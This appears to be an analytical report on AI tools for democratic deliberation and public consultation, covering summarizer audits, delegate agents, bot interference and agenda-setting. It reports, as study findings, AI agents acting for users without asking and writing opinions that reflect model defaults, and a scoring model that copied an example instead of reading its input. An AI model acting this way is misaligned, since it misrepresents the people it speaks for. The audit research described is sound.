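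*Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine largely removes that side because participants never meet. Its developers acknowledge that trust and empathy may suffer, and say nobody yet knows how much this affects whether people accept the outcome. They also note that the system assumes contributions are sincere, although people might word theirs to sway the result.

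### Sending a delegate

Habermolt, a public website, takes people out of most of the process. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join deliberations without asking. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents propose. The Schulze method combines the rankings to pick a winner. The statements come from many agents instead of one central model, but that helps only if the agents write differently from one another.

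*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), the developers' report on the first 140 deliberations on their site, suggests that agents writing opinions for users often don't capture those users' own views. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical in direction) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the comparison is rough. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The developers suspect that the opinions partly reflect the models' own default views.

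They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found a trade-off between representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on. Two AI judges rated how well a policymaker could act on each statement, using a five-point scale. The site's elected statements averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other, while statements from a single request for something specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed sharply about how well those specific statements represented participants. One preferred them to a plain summary in 87% of the clear-cut comparisons, and the other in only 26%.

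Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that looks most likely to misrepresent them. Eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had revised one.

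## What do free-text summarizers leave out or overweight?

People using the Habermas Machine rank the texts it generates and criticize the winner, but most summarizers don't give contributors that chance. A resident whose point is missing from the report may never find out, so somebody else has to check what the software left out.

### Rating 750 summaries

Much of the evidence comes from DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* It contains responses to ten questions, each answered by 300 different Americans. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as "How has AI changed your life?"

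Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of batches of these 3,000 opinions. For each summary, the researchers recruited six new people, 4,500 in all. They first wrote down their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

- Representativeness: how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it provides.
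- Neutrality: whether it gives a balanced view of the issue.
- Policy approval: whether the rater would want policymakers to use it for decisions.

The raters hadn't written any of the opinions in the batch, so a low rating for representativeness might mean only that nobody in the batch shared the rater's view, not that the summary was flawed.

People can't rate every summary against every opinion, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to do it. It predicts the four ratings from a question, one person's opinion and a summary. They used it to score 18 models, which each summarized 10 to 300 opinions at a time. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.125 corresponds to one point on the raters' scale.

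The 18 models had similar average scores. GPT-5 mini had the highest, 0.622, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the lowest, 0.550, a difference of little more than half a point on the five-point scale. Eleven models did better on the two-sided questions, probably because the answers to those vary less.

The reliability of these scores depends on the judge. Its predictions of representativeness correlated at 0.50 with people's actual ratings, so they account for about a quarter of the variation. General-purpose models did worse at the same task, even after seeing worked examples. But on two new topics, phones in schools and flexible working, the judge's rank correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. A city couldn't rely on it to check a summary about a road charge without first collecting ratings on that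 topic.

The judge's averages are more trustworthy than any single score because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of opinions, but systematic errors remain. If the judge tends to give unusual opinions match scores that are too low, every model will appear to underrepresent them.

### Who is in the minority?

One way the researchers identified minority opinions was to ask people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. They did this for 1,000 new opinions on a question about tariffs and 1,000 on the one about AI. They counted people who answered yes as the minority and compared them with everyone else, including those who were unsure. Every model's summaries scored lower on representativeness for the minority than for everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 on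 AI.

For all ten original questions, the researchers instead used embeddings to find opinions unlike the others. The average gap between these outliers and the remaining opinions was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers picked groups of the same size at random.

Both methods are indirect. People can be wrong about what most Americans think, and someone on the popular side may consider her reasons unusual. An outlier may hold an unpopular view, or may have told an odd story or written in an odd style. Embeddings handle negation poorly, so they could also miss a person who uses the same words as everyone else to say the opposite. A text that is unlike the other opinions will usually be unlike a short summary of them too, so part of the 0.036 is built into the method, and comparing it with random groups doesn't remove that part. The tariff result is more convincing because it relies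 on self-reports, which don't have this problem, but it concerns a single question.

It is also unclear how big the gap should be. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would say less about a view that 5% hold than about one that 60% hold, and the 5% would probably feel less well represented. The serious failure is leaving out a view altogether, and an average gap doesn't show how often that happens.

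Overall scores also show little about how models treat minorities. Suppose 5% of contributors score 0.08 lower than everyone else on representativeness. This lowers the overall average by 0.004, about the margin of error on most of the models' overall scores. An organizer who picks the model with the best average is therefore barely selecting for how well it represents small groups.

A summarizer can leave out a minority without breaking anonymity, the requirement to treat all commenters alike. Suppose it drops every view held by fewer than 5% of commenters. If a member of a small group swapped comments with a member of the majority, each view would have as many supporters as before, so the summarizer would drop the same ones. Majority voting also treats all voters alike, even though the losing side gets nothing. If the 5% cut-off applies to every proposition, the summarizer doesn't favour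 any proposition either. A small group can still complain that it lacks representation in the sense that Halpern and colleagues made precise for Polis. For instance, a group making up 5% of the public is large enough to claim a place on a list of 20 statements.

### More comments, in a different order

The average score rose as batches grew from 10 to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models fail to make use of larger inputs. The result could also be read more favourably, because a summary of 300 opinions has to represent three times as many people as a summary of 100, and the two scored about the same.

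An organizer might save money by giving the model only 100 comments chosen at random. A view held by 1% of the public, or 10,000 people in a city of a million, would be missing from about 37% of such samples (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

The paper's introduction lists sensitivity to input order among its findings, but its own test, mentioned earlier, found no consistent advantage for any position in the list. That test compared average scores at different positions and didn't check whether shuffling the list changed the summary. A summary could change with every shuffle even if no position had an advantage on average.

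Anonymity requires the stronger property. If two residents swap comments, the model receives the same texts in a different order. If the summary then attributes a different view of the road charge to the public, anonymity fails, even if nobody could have predicted which resident would benefit.

### Left out or misquoted?

In the European Parliament debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied, every speech has a named speaker, so the researchers could check how each person fared. They had a separate model read only the finished summary and extract whatever it attributed to each speaker. Software then compared the extract with the original speech by matching words with similar meanings. The comparison gives two scores:

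- Recall is the share of the speech that found its way into the summary. Low recall means omission.
- Precision is the share of the extract that the speech supports. Low precision means misstatement.

They use an invented debate about office spending to show why this is needed. John supports buying more doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo would prefer pastries. The table compares a standard score for the whole text with an average over the three speakers.

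| Summary | Whole text | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The standard scoring method ranks a summary that reverses two people's opinions above an accurate paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately ranks the accurate paraphrase higher, but only by a small margin. Small differences in these scores may therefore reflect wording rather than substance.

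In a dataset of 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006, models that summarized a whole debate at once tended to neglect speakers in the middle. Two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late speakers and completely ignored many in the middle. The effect was weakest in GPT-5.

The models probably cause much of the effect of a speech's position, because differences between the speeches wouldn't explain why some models favoured the start and others the end of the same debates, or why the effect shrank when the models summarized each speech separately. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't shuffle the speeches, so part of the effect may arise because people who open a debate give speeches that are easier to summarize. To the extent that the models cause the effect, they break anonymity, because if two members exchanged speeches, different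 arguments would reach the summary.

The Claude models' summaries also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, as did Phi-4's once the speech-by-speech method had reduced the effect of speaking order. The difference was mainly in recall, so the models were leaving out more of what the other parties said rather than misquoting them. The scoring complicates this interpretation because it gives perfect precision for any speaker the summary never mentions.

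The study doesn't establish what the models were responding to, so it's unclear which condition they violated. If they responded to names or party labels, they violated anonymity, because the same speech would fare better from a socialist than from a conservative. If they responded to left-wing content, they violated systematicity, because a left-wing proposal would need less support than a right-wing one to get into the summary. They would still satisfy anonymity in that case, since members could exchange speeches without changing what the summary covered.

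The summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, most clearly when Claude models wrote them, although speaking order mattered more. The gap remained when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations, which Cunningham and colleagues suspect had already lost information. They also acknowledge that their software for comparing texts across languages is less reliable for less common languages, so the summarizing may account for only part of the gap. In a city's consultation, a resident's view of the road charge could be represented less faithfully than a neighbor's identical view because it was written in Polish.

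Misstating a view does a different kind of damage from omitting it. If a model records an opponent as a supporter, that person's judgment is wrong before aggregation begins, and no aggregation rule can correct it. Suppose that slightly more than 200,000 of the constructed city's 700,000 opponents wrote that they would pay the charge if the night buses ran. If the software filed these comments under "supports the charge", the report would show a majority in favour.

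### Nobody checked for contradictions

A summary can do well on DeliberationBank's ratings and still contradict itself. In the constructed city, the text that attributes all three majority views to the public is inconsistent, but it matches every citizen on two of the three propositions. Every consistent text matches fewer on average. If people rate representativeness by how much of their own view they find in a text, the inconsistent text will get the highest average rating.

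Some raters might notice the contradiction and give the summary a lower score for policy approval, but none of the four ratings specifically measures consistency. The ten questions also cover separate topics, and the researchers didn't record each person's views on a set of linked propositions, so nobody can tell from the data whether a summary's claims about the public are consistent with each other.

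The parliamentary study tests attribution by comparing the views a summary assigns to each speaker with that speaker's own speech. A summary that names the speakers can report members' conflicting views without being inconsistent. It risks inconsistency when it includes claims such as "Parliament believes", which speaker-by-speaker scores don't cover.

A direct test would start with people whose judgments on linked propositions are known, turn those judgments into comments, summarize the comments, and check whether the summary is consistent. Neither study did this, so neither estimates how often summarizers produce the contradictions that the theorems describe.

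### Government use

The British government's tool Consult was first used on a Scottish Government consultation. DSIT's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (May 2025) reported "nearly identical results" after expert review, including on which themes mattered most to policymakers. The comparison was apparently with what officials would have found by hand. Consult was still in trial then, and the government hoped it would eventually save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

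This is reasonable evidence that the software and the experts together can find the main themes. It is weaker evidence about the software alone, because the experts had already reviewed its work. A ranking of themes also depends mostly on the biggest ones, so two analyses could agree on the top ten while one missed a point that 1% of respondents made.

Matching human analysts is a limited standard. If officials and software both count themes one at a time, their totals could match exactly and still not show how many residents both worry about congestion and think a charge would work.

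France's 2019 Grand Débat came closer to the scale of a whole public, but it predates today's language models, so it mainly shows how much text a government may have to process. It drew 1.9 million online submissions, while the largest input in the DeliberationBank study was 1,000 comments. A view held by one contributor in a thousand would account for about 1,900 submissions in France but only one comment in the study's largest batches.

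A full comparison with human analysts is hardly possible for a consultation as large as the Grand Débat. At the pace the OECD gives for British consultations, 25 analysts would need almost 16 years to analyze it. Officials can check a sample, but one small enough to read may miss rare views.

### Deciding who counts

Treating everyone alike also requires deciding who counts as "everyone". In late 2023, the British government consulted the public on phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes. It received 118,756 responses, excluded 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots, and analysed the remaining 27,921, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

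Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath investigated the episode for the journal *Tobacco Control*, using the published reports and a freedom of information request. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), almost all the excluded responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while about 80% of valid respondents supported them. Including the bots would have reversed the result, cutting support to about 19% even if every valid respondent had answered that question.

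The bots were crude. The government noticed that their answers didn't fit the path a person takes through the online form, and that many identical responses arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that the excluded responses contained no free text, and that all but two of them answered just three multiple-choice questions. Maani and Gilmore couldn't independently verify the government's classification or establish who was behind the campaign.

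These responses contained no text for a free-text summarizer to process, so they would not have changed its list of themes. Later consultations may lack this protection, because a language model can write 90,000 comments that differ in length, tone and argument. A summarizer would probably treat them like real ones. Checking for repeated wording would not expose such a campaign, but checking internet addresses and arrival times might.

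Checks for repeated wording can also flag letters from real people, since campaign groups often give their supporters a text to copy. If 5,000 residents send the same letter, anonymity requires the city to count 5,000 people, but software that merges duplicates would count one. The government looked at several signs together, which makes this mistake less likely. A summarizer that groups similar claims can make it even if nobody has decided how to treat copied letters.

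The UK government made a deliberate exception to anonymity by weighing valid responses differently depending on who sent them. The form asked all respondents to disclose links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The government summarized their views but didn't consider them when deciding its policy, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The form didn't ask about links to the vaping industry, and the government acknowledges that vape retailers were among the respondents.

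Officials also processed the answers from organizations and individuals differently. They sorted the written answers of the 896 organizations into themes by hand. For the 27,025 individuals, software grouped similar answers, and at least two officials then named each theme based on its typical words and a sample of quotations. Officials might therefore never have read an unusual argument from a private citizen, though they would have read the same argument from a charity.

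The people who replied were also unrepresentative of the public. Those aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents but 8.7% of the population, while those aged 45 to 54 made up 24.3% of respondents but 13.2% of the population. A summarizer could treat every comment alike and still give the oldest people's views too little weight. Counting each of their comments about 3.6 times would bring their share roughly into line with the population, but respondents would then no longer count equally.

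## Who sets the agenda in real projects, and does it change the findings?

Besides deciding whose comments count, somebody has to decide what people comment on. An official in the constructed city could reverse the result just by choosing which propositions to ask about. How much this matters in practice depends on who makes such choices. Four documented projects divided them as follows:

| Project | Who set the topic | Who wrote the items | Who chose among them |
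|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, US, 2023 | Organizers | Participants, after 21 examples from the organizers | Organizers removed most, and participants' votes ranked the rest |
| Virtual citizens' assembly, UK, 2023 | Researchers | A language model | Researchers removed some, and earlier participants rated the rest |
| Expert panels in deliberative polls, 2023–24 | Organizers | Participants | Moderators |
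| AI strategy consultation, Canada, 2025–26 | Government | Respondents | Language models and officials |

### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. The rules would form a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model is trained to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the paper on this work, describes the organizers' choices in unusual detail and calls several of them subjective.

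The organizers recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They told participants that a team of AI researchers would use the results to train a chatbot. By framing the task this way, the organizers had already set much of the agenda. Participants could have submitted statements saying that a regulator should write the rules, or that nobody should build the chatbot, but the organizers would probably have removed them as irrelevant.

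Participants voted on one another's statements in a modified version of Polis. The organizers started with 21 "seed statements" of their own as examples, because people in pilots without them were often confused and made out-of-scope proposals. Seven of the seeds came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. The others covered a range of views, including that AI should put the needs of marginalized communities first and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

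The paper argues that the seeds probably made no material difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The organizers didn't test this, and one of their rules counts against it. People had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could write one. The first people to write had therefore just voted on all 21 seeds, and later participants voted on what they wrote. The seven borrowed seeds may also account for some of the roughly 50% overlap in concepts that the researchers counted between the public's constitution and Anthropic's.

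Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators removed about three quarters of them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses data from four other Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, where moderators removed roughly half of the statements. Removing duplicates and nonsense does little harm, but irrelevance is harder to judge. The organizers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. That is true, but the people who proposed it may have wanted Anthropic to build a chatbot that could.

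The organizers limited the public's constitution to 95 ideas, drawn from the top-ranked statements, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95. Matching the number made the two easier to compare and the training less likely to fail. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, which a statement gets if 85% of each of the two opinion groups agrees with it. A statement with 95% support in one group and 75% in the other would just miss, as did the median statement, which scored 0.70.

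Finally, the organizers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording can create conflicts between principles, because a chatbot can easily be both respectful and honest, but the most respectful response may not be the most honest one. Participants voted only on the original statements. The organizers didn't settle what should happen when principles conflict, and left such trade-offs to the model.

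Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well at language and mathematics. So the choice of constitution had an effect, but with only one public constitution, the experiment can't separate the participants' influence from the organizers'.

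The organizers published their data and code, and suggested that future work test how sensitive the results are to choices like theirs. Even after the list is final, much depends on who or what applies it. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and others of constitutions inferred from preference data, in which different "executors" of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

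### Nine questions out of 5,500

The Habermas Machine's virtual assembly discussed nine questions, and its members seem to have had no part in choosing them. Tessler and colleagues had a language model write many questions from a small set of examples, then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. Dong and colleagues report that the researchers picked the nine from these using earlier participants' ratings of how important the topics were. The nine included questions on the minimum wage, the retirement age, rejoining the European Union, free childcare and net zero by 2050.

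The ratings gave the public some influence, but mostly through people from an online recruitment platform, while the assembly was a carefully drawn sample of the country. Rating also gives people no way to raise a topic that the model never wrote about or that the researchers removed.

The wording matters too. The asylum question was whether Britain should make it easier to enter the country. People who wanted stricter rules and people who were happy with the present ones could both only say no. After the deliberation, 51% supported easier entry, but the result didn't show how many of the rest wanted stricter rules.

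Organizers can also ask the general public for a topic. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) reports that a Swiss citizens' assembly in 2025 took up rising healthcare costs after over 40% of respondents in preliminary surveys chose that topic. Theory is less helpful for setting the agenda than for recruiting participants. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the mathematics of deliberation is most developed for selecting participants, and lists how to explore a large space of proposals among the open questions.

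### Which questions reach the experts?

In a deliberative poll, each group of about ten people proposes questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only 5 to 15 questions in total, so a moderator chooses which ones to ask. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited 12 such sessions from three polls on American electoral reform, AI chatbots and AI agents.

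Their measure builds on justified representation, the guarantee for large groups discussed in connection with Polis. In a session with 56 proposed questions and seven places, eight people are enough to claim a place. A group shares a complaint if some question left off the slate would suit every member better than any question on the slate suits any of them. The score is the size of the largest such group divided by the number of people needed to claim a place. Lower scores are better, and a slate fails if it scores 1 or more, which in this session means that eight or more people share a complaint. The best slate in that session left at most three people with a shared complaint, so it scored 3/8, or 0.375.

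The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar each question was to the one a participant had proposed, because nobody had asked participants which questions they preferred. The table shows their results, averaged over the 12 sessions. The language model, GPT-4o, wrote new questions to summarize the proposed ones.

| Method | Average score | Sessions with a score above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions | 1.25 | 12 |
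| Moderators' choice | 1.10 | 6 |
| Language model, average of 100 runs | 0.82 | 3 |
| Language model, best of 100 runs | 0.44 | 0 |
| Best choice of participants' questions | 0.37 | 0 |

The average model slate scored better than the moderators' in ten sessions and worse in two, though in three of the 12 the difference was tiny. The two best methods have an unfair advantage, because the researchers picked those slates using the same measure they then used to score them. Moderators may also have had other aims, such as choosing questions that the experts on the panel could answer. The audit treats each proposed question as one person, so it doesn't measure how well a slate served people who proposed nothing.

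Similarity is also weak evidence of whether a question is loaded. In the first session on electoral reform, a participant asked whether proportional representation would help with gerrymandering. The best model slate included the question "How would proportional representation impact party systems and mitigate political polarization?" This wording assumes that proportional representation would mitigate polarization, so an expert who disagrees has to start by disputing the question.

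The method is now part of the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which over 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that software can produce "Superquestions" for the experts within minutes of the small groups finishing. The platform also affects what the groups discuss, because when it privately encourages a quiet participant to speak, it can suggest the arguments the group has covered least.

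### Questions that assume the plan

Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy had 26 questions under eight headings, including AI adoption, commercialization and public trust. More than 11,000 people sent over 64,600 responses. Language models sorted the responses, and officials reviewed the results at several stages. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the official summaries, on education and on trust, with the English responses they summarized.

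Each summary had six sentences. Mahajan used embeddings to measure how close each person's response was to the nearest summary sentence, and counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% were excluded under each heading, which means little because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that cut-off. The differences between groups are more informative. The trust summary excluded 88% of the 193 people whose responses expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, but none of the 503 who wrote about building public trust. The education summary excluded 79% of those who criticized educational technology and none of those who wrote about workforce skills.

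Mahajan blames the way language models summarize, but the questions may be just as responsible, and either cause would produce these numbers. If a government asks how to build trust in AI, a person who wants no AI at all gives an answer that doesn't fit the question, and a summary organized around the question has little room for it.

The pattern also has exceptions. The education summary covered nearly everyone in a cluster that was sceptical of AI in schools, and half of those who wanted trust through transparency and regulation counted as excluded. The trust summary includes a sentence about strong scepticism. Embeddings handle negation poorly, and the audit had no summary by human analysts for comparison. Mahajan filtered out off-topic responses before the audit, partly on a language model's judgment, so the people who most firmly rejected the questions may be missing from the audit as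 well.

### Changing the agenda while opinions stay the same

The cleanest test would be to split participants at random into two groups, give each group different seed statements, themes or wording, and compare the resulting reports. None of the four projects did this, so the evidence comes from narrower experiments.

Bonnefon's experiment with the positive and negative descriptions of an employee is still the most direct test of the effect of wording. Changing only the wording shifted the share of people who followed the votes on the separate traits by 16 percentage points.

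The expert-panel audit shows how much the results can vary when only the input order and the model's random choices change. De and colleagues shuffled the participants' questions and ran the same prompt 100 times for each session. In one session on AI chatbots, with 293 questions and 11 places on the slate, the average score was 1.05 and the best was 0.56. An average above 1 means that some runs failed the test, but in the best run no group reached even 60% of the size needed for a failure. Moderators who run the software once cannot tell whether their slate passes unless they also run the audit.

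*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) varied the rule that decides which arguments people see before they vote, using about 17,000 simulated polls in which software agents wrote arguments, endorsed them and voted. The paper's own rule uses only public endorsements and links between arguments. Its coverage, the share of available reasons that voters saw, was only about 0.03 below the most that any rule could have achieved. Timing reduced coverage by far more, about 0.16, because early voters can't see arguments that nobody has written yet. When a coordinated group of outsiders flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 if the rule adjusted for the number of authors. Real voters might react differently, but the simulation suggests that organizers should worry about when people join and who is writing at least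 as much as about the ranking formula.

Vague wording seems less useful to an agenda setter than one might expect. Dong and colleagues call a statement ambiguous if people disagree about which concrete cases it would allow. In their four Polis conversations, more ambiguous statements didn't win broader support across groups. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, the more ambiguous ones had fewer people strongly agreeing and about as many disagreeing. This is only a correlation, and language models stood in for the people judging the cases. In a check on 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated at 0.48 with scores from real people.

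### Do a model's own leanings enter the agenda?

A model that writes candidate questions, as one did for the British assembly, or names the themes in a set of comments could favour topics that were common in its training data. There is little direct evidence on this. Claude's votes in the Bowling Green experiment were closer to the more progressive group's, but how a model votes on statements doesn't show which topics it would raise.

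*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from discussions among AI agents, with no human participants. Each agent received a starting position and some of the facts about a moral dispute or news issue. After three rounds, groups of GPT-4.1 agents had lost up to 72% of the facts most important to the issue, while groups using Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 had lost between 22% and 38%. The agents' final positions also stayed close to those the underlying model already tended to favour.

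If the same thing happened when a model summarized comments in stages, its leanings could affect which facts a council considered. The study doesn't test that. Its agents argued with one another and moved towards agreement, while a summarizer has instructions to report what other people think.

### Human agendas and hidden agendas

Defenders of these tools can reply that every consultation needs an agenda and that people have always chosen it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that in a conventional citizens' assembly, an advisory group usually picks the learning materials and most of the experts, though members can ask for others. Bacchi (2024), in *citizens assemblies and wpr some thoughts*, argues that how the question is framed always limits what such forums can recommend. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, calls many of them "consensus machines"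 that stabilize the existing order. Referendums have the same problem. Quebec's 1995 vote on sovereignty failed by barely a percentage point, on a question that left real doubt about what a yes would mean. Canada later gave its House of Commons the power to judge whether such questions are clear.

The expert-panel audit supports this reply, since the moderators' slates failed in half of the sessions. So we shouldn't distrust questions only because a model chose them. But a moderator's habits affect the sessions they run, while a prompt built into a popular platform can push hundreds of deliberations in the same direction without being noticed by someone who watches only one.

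It also matters whether people can see what the agenda setter did. Anyone who decides what a group will consider sets its agenda. The agenda is hidden if the people affected can't find out who decided, by what rule, or what was left out.

A rule that sets the agenda can be very restrictive without being hidden. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, describes an online deliberation with 44 tables of ten, where each table could forward only ideas that everyone at it could live with. Tang says openly that this stops the most drastic proposals from getting past the table. If 70% of the public can live with an idea, all ten people at a random table will accept it less than 3% of the time, so only about one of the 44 tables would forward it unless the discussion changed people's minds. But the participants knew the rule and could object to it.

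The public constitution falls somewhere in between. Researchers can use the published data to work out which statements a lower cut-off would have included, but a participant who read only the final principles would not see what the organizers had removed. A Canadian who read only the six sentences on trust would be in much the same position.

Syed and colleagues argue that binding votes should not use a hidden selection rule, however well it performs. They compare the issue to secret voting, whose defenders don't claim that it shows what people want more accurately than a show of hands. If the rule is published, a person who objects to the selection can check the inputs or argue against the rule. An official in the constructed city could still ask only about congestion and whether a charge would reduce it, and then announce that residents' answers justify the charge. But residents who saw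 the questionnaire could point out that nobody had asked them whether they wanted the charge.

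## How could a tool's hidden choices be tested and disclosed?

Residents can see what a city didn't ask by reading its published questionnaire, but a summarizer's choices are harder to see. Outsiders can look for them by changing the input in a controlled way and comparing the resulting reports.

The six tests in the table are based on the theorems' conditions. The first two adapt checks that researchers already use on other AI systems. This report proposes the last four, which have no track record.

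| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass doesn't show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same comments again | Chance affects the report | That the tool responds to what people wrote | A working copy of the tool |
| Shuffle the comments and swap the authors' names | The tool breaks anonymity | That people with different writing styles fare equally well | A working copy, and the names and order it received |
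| Add, remove, reword or negate a proposition | The agenda setter's choices affect the report | That no other change would matter | A working copy with editable questions, themes and prompts |
| Compare a premise-based report with a conclusion-based one | The choice of rule decides the outcome | That the premises are the reasons people care about | Each person's views on all the linked propositions |
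| Work out what the reported claims jointly imply | The report commits the public to something most people reject | That each claim is accurate | The report, and a count of who accepts the implied proposition |
| Submit two piles of comments with equal totals but different combinations of views | The tool loses track of which views go together | That it can handle messier, real comments | A working copy |

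### Reruns and shuffles

A report that changes after a shuffle might have changed without one. To account for this, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that handle both text and images, takes the share of answers that change when the order changes and subtracts the share that change when the order stays the same. If a summarizer reverses its position on the road charge in 25% of shuffles and 10% of reruns in the same order, the order accounts for 15 percentage points.

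Shuffling a tool's inputs twice isn't enough to test whether their order affects its output. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a model that picks one of several options, and looked at the questions on which the order of the options could change its answer. Two random orders revealed this effect on 77% of these questions when there were three options, but only 48% when there were twelve. Rarer effects take far more shuffles to detect. If only one shuffle in 20 changes a report, an auditor needs 59 shuffles for a 95% chance of seeing a change.

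A tool can also pass both tests by ignoring its input, as a summarizer would if it always wrote "residents hold a range of views." *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) describes a model that scored web pages for redundancy. All seven pairs of repeated runs matched exactly, but in all 77 runs the model copied the pattern of scores from an example in its instructions. Its scores didn't change when the researchers altered the pages.

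### Two piles with the same totals

The other tests therefore change what people say. Suppose an auditor writes two piles of 1,000 comments each about the road charge. Each comment gives a view on *p* (congestion is serious) and *q* (a charge would reduce it). By the agreed rule, *r* (introduce the charge) holds exactly when *p* and *q* both hold. The first pile copies the views of the constructed city on a smaller scale, and the second does the same for the earlier variation in which most citizens want the charge.

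| View in the comment | First pile | Second pile |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts *p* and *q* | 300 | 640 |
| Accepts only *p* | 360 | 20 |
| Accepts only *q* | 340 | 0 |
| Accepts neither | 0 | 340 |
| Total accepting *p* | 660 | 660 |
| Total accepting *q* | 640 | 640 |

In the first pile, 30% of the writers have both reasons for a charge, and in the second 64% do. A useful summarizer should produce clearly different reports for the two piles. But a pipeline that splits comments into claims and counts each claim separately can do so only by chance, because both piles contain the same claims in the same numbers. The auditor can discover this without seeing any code.

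Suppose the report on the first pile reads, "Most residents consider congestion serious. Most also think a charge would reduce it." Both sentences are accurate. But a reader who takes them as the public's view and applies the agreed rule would conclude *r*, which 70% of the writers reject. The report therefore fails the fifth test. In a real consultation that never asked about *r*, the auditor would need a separate poll to measure support for it. A random sample of 1,000 residents would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

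The premise-based and conclusion-based rules also produce opposite reports on the first pile, one for the charge and one against it. On the second pile, both reports are for the charge, so the choice of rule makes no difference there.

For the agenda test, the auditor could keep the comments the same and add *r* to the prompt's list of topics. If the tool now reports that residents doubt a charge would work, it is behaving like the distance-based rule. The city should know about this, though it isn't necessarily a defect, because a tool may have good reason to consider linked propositions together. The auditor could also negate *q*, which should change the report's wording but not its meaning. These tests don't show whether a different public question would have drawn different comments. Finding that out would take a randomized experiment with residents.

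### Auditing from published comments

Outsiders can learn something even without a working copy of the tool. Mahajan audited Canada's AI consultation using only the official summaries and the responses, which the government published under an open licence. In one check, Mahajan compared each six-sentence summary with six responses drawn at random. On average, participants' responses were closer in meaning to the random six than to the official sentences, with similarity scores of 0.565 against 0.514 on education and 0.579 against 0.533 on trust.

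The random quotations may have scored higher than the official report partly because of style, since members of the public tend to write more like one another than like officials. Mahajan treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. For example, if a summary rewords "AI will destroy the teaching profession" as "concerns about job displacement", the similarity drops even though the summary still includes the point.

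Of the 2,392 people who answered under both headings, 154 counted as excluded from both summaries, when about 54 would be expected if the two exclusions were unrelated. Short responses also scored lower. Some people may therefore be poorly represented on any topic because of how they write, and a shuffle test can't detect this.

### What organizers could publish

In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an essay from August 2026, Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for governments that use AI to process public input:

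- Fidelity: the result reflects what people actually said.
- Plurality: it preserves their disagreements.
- Traceability: readers can follow it back to the evidence.
- Contestability: the people it represents can challenge it.
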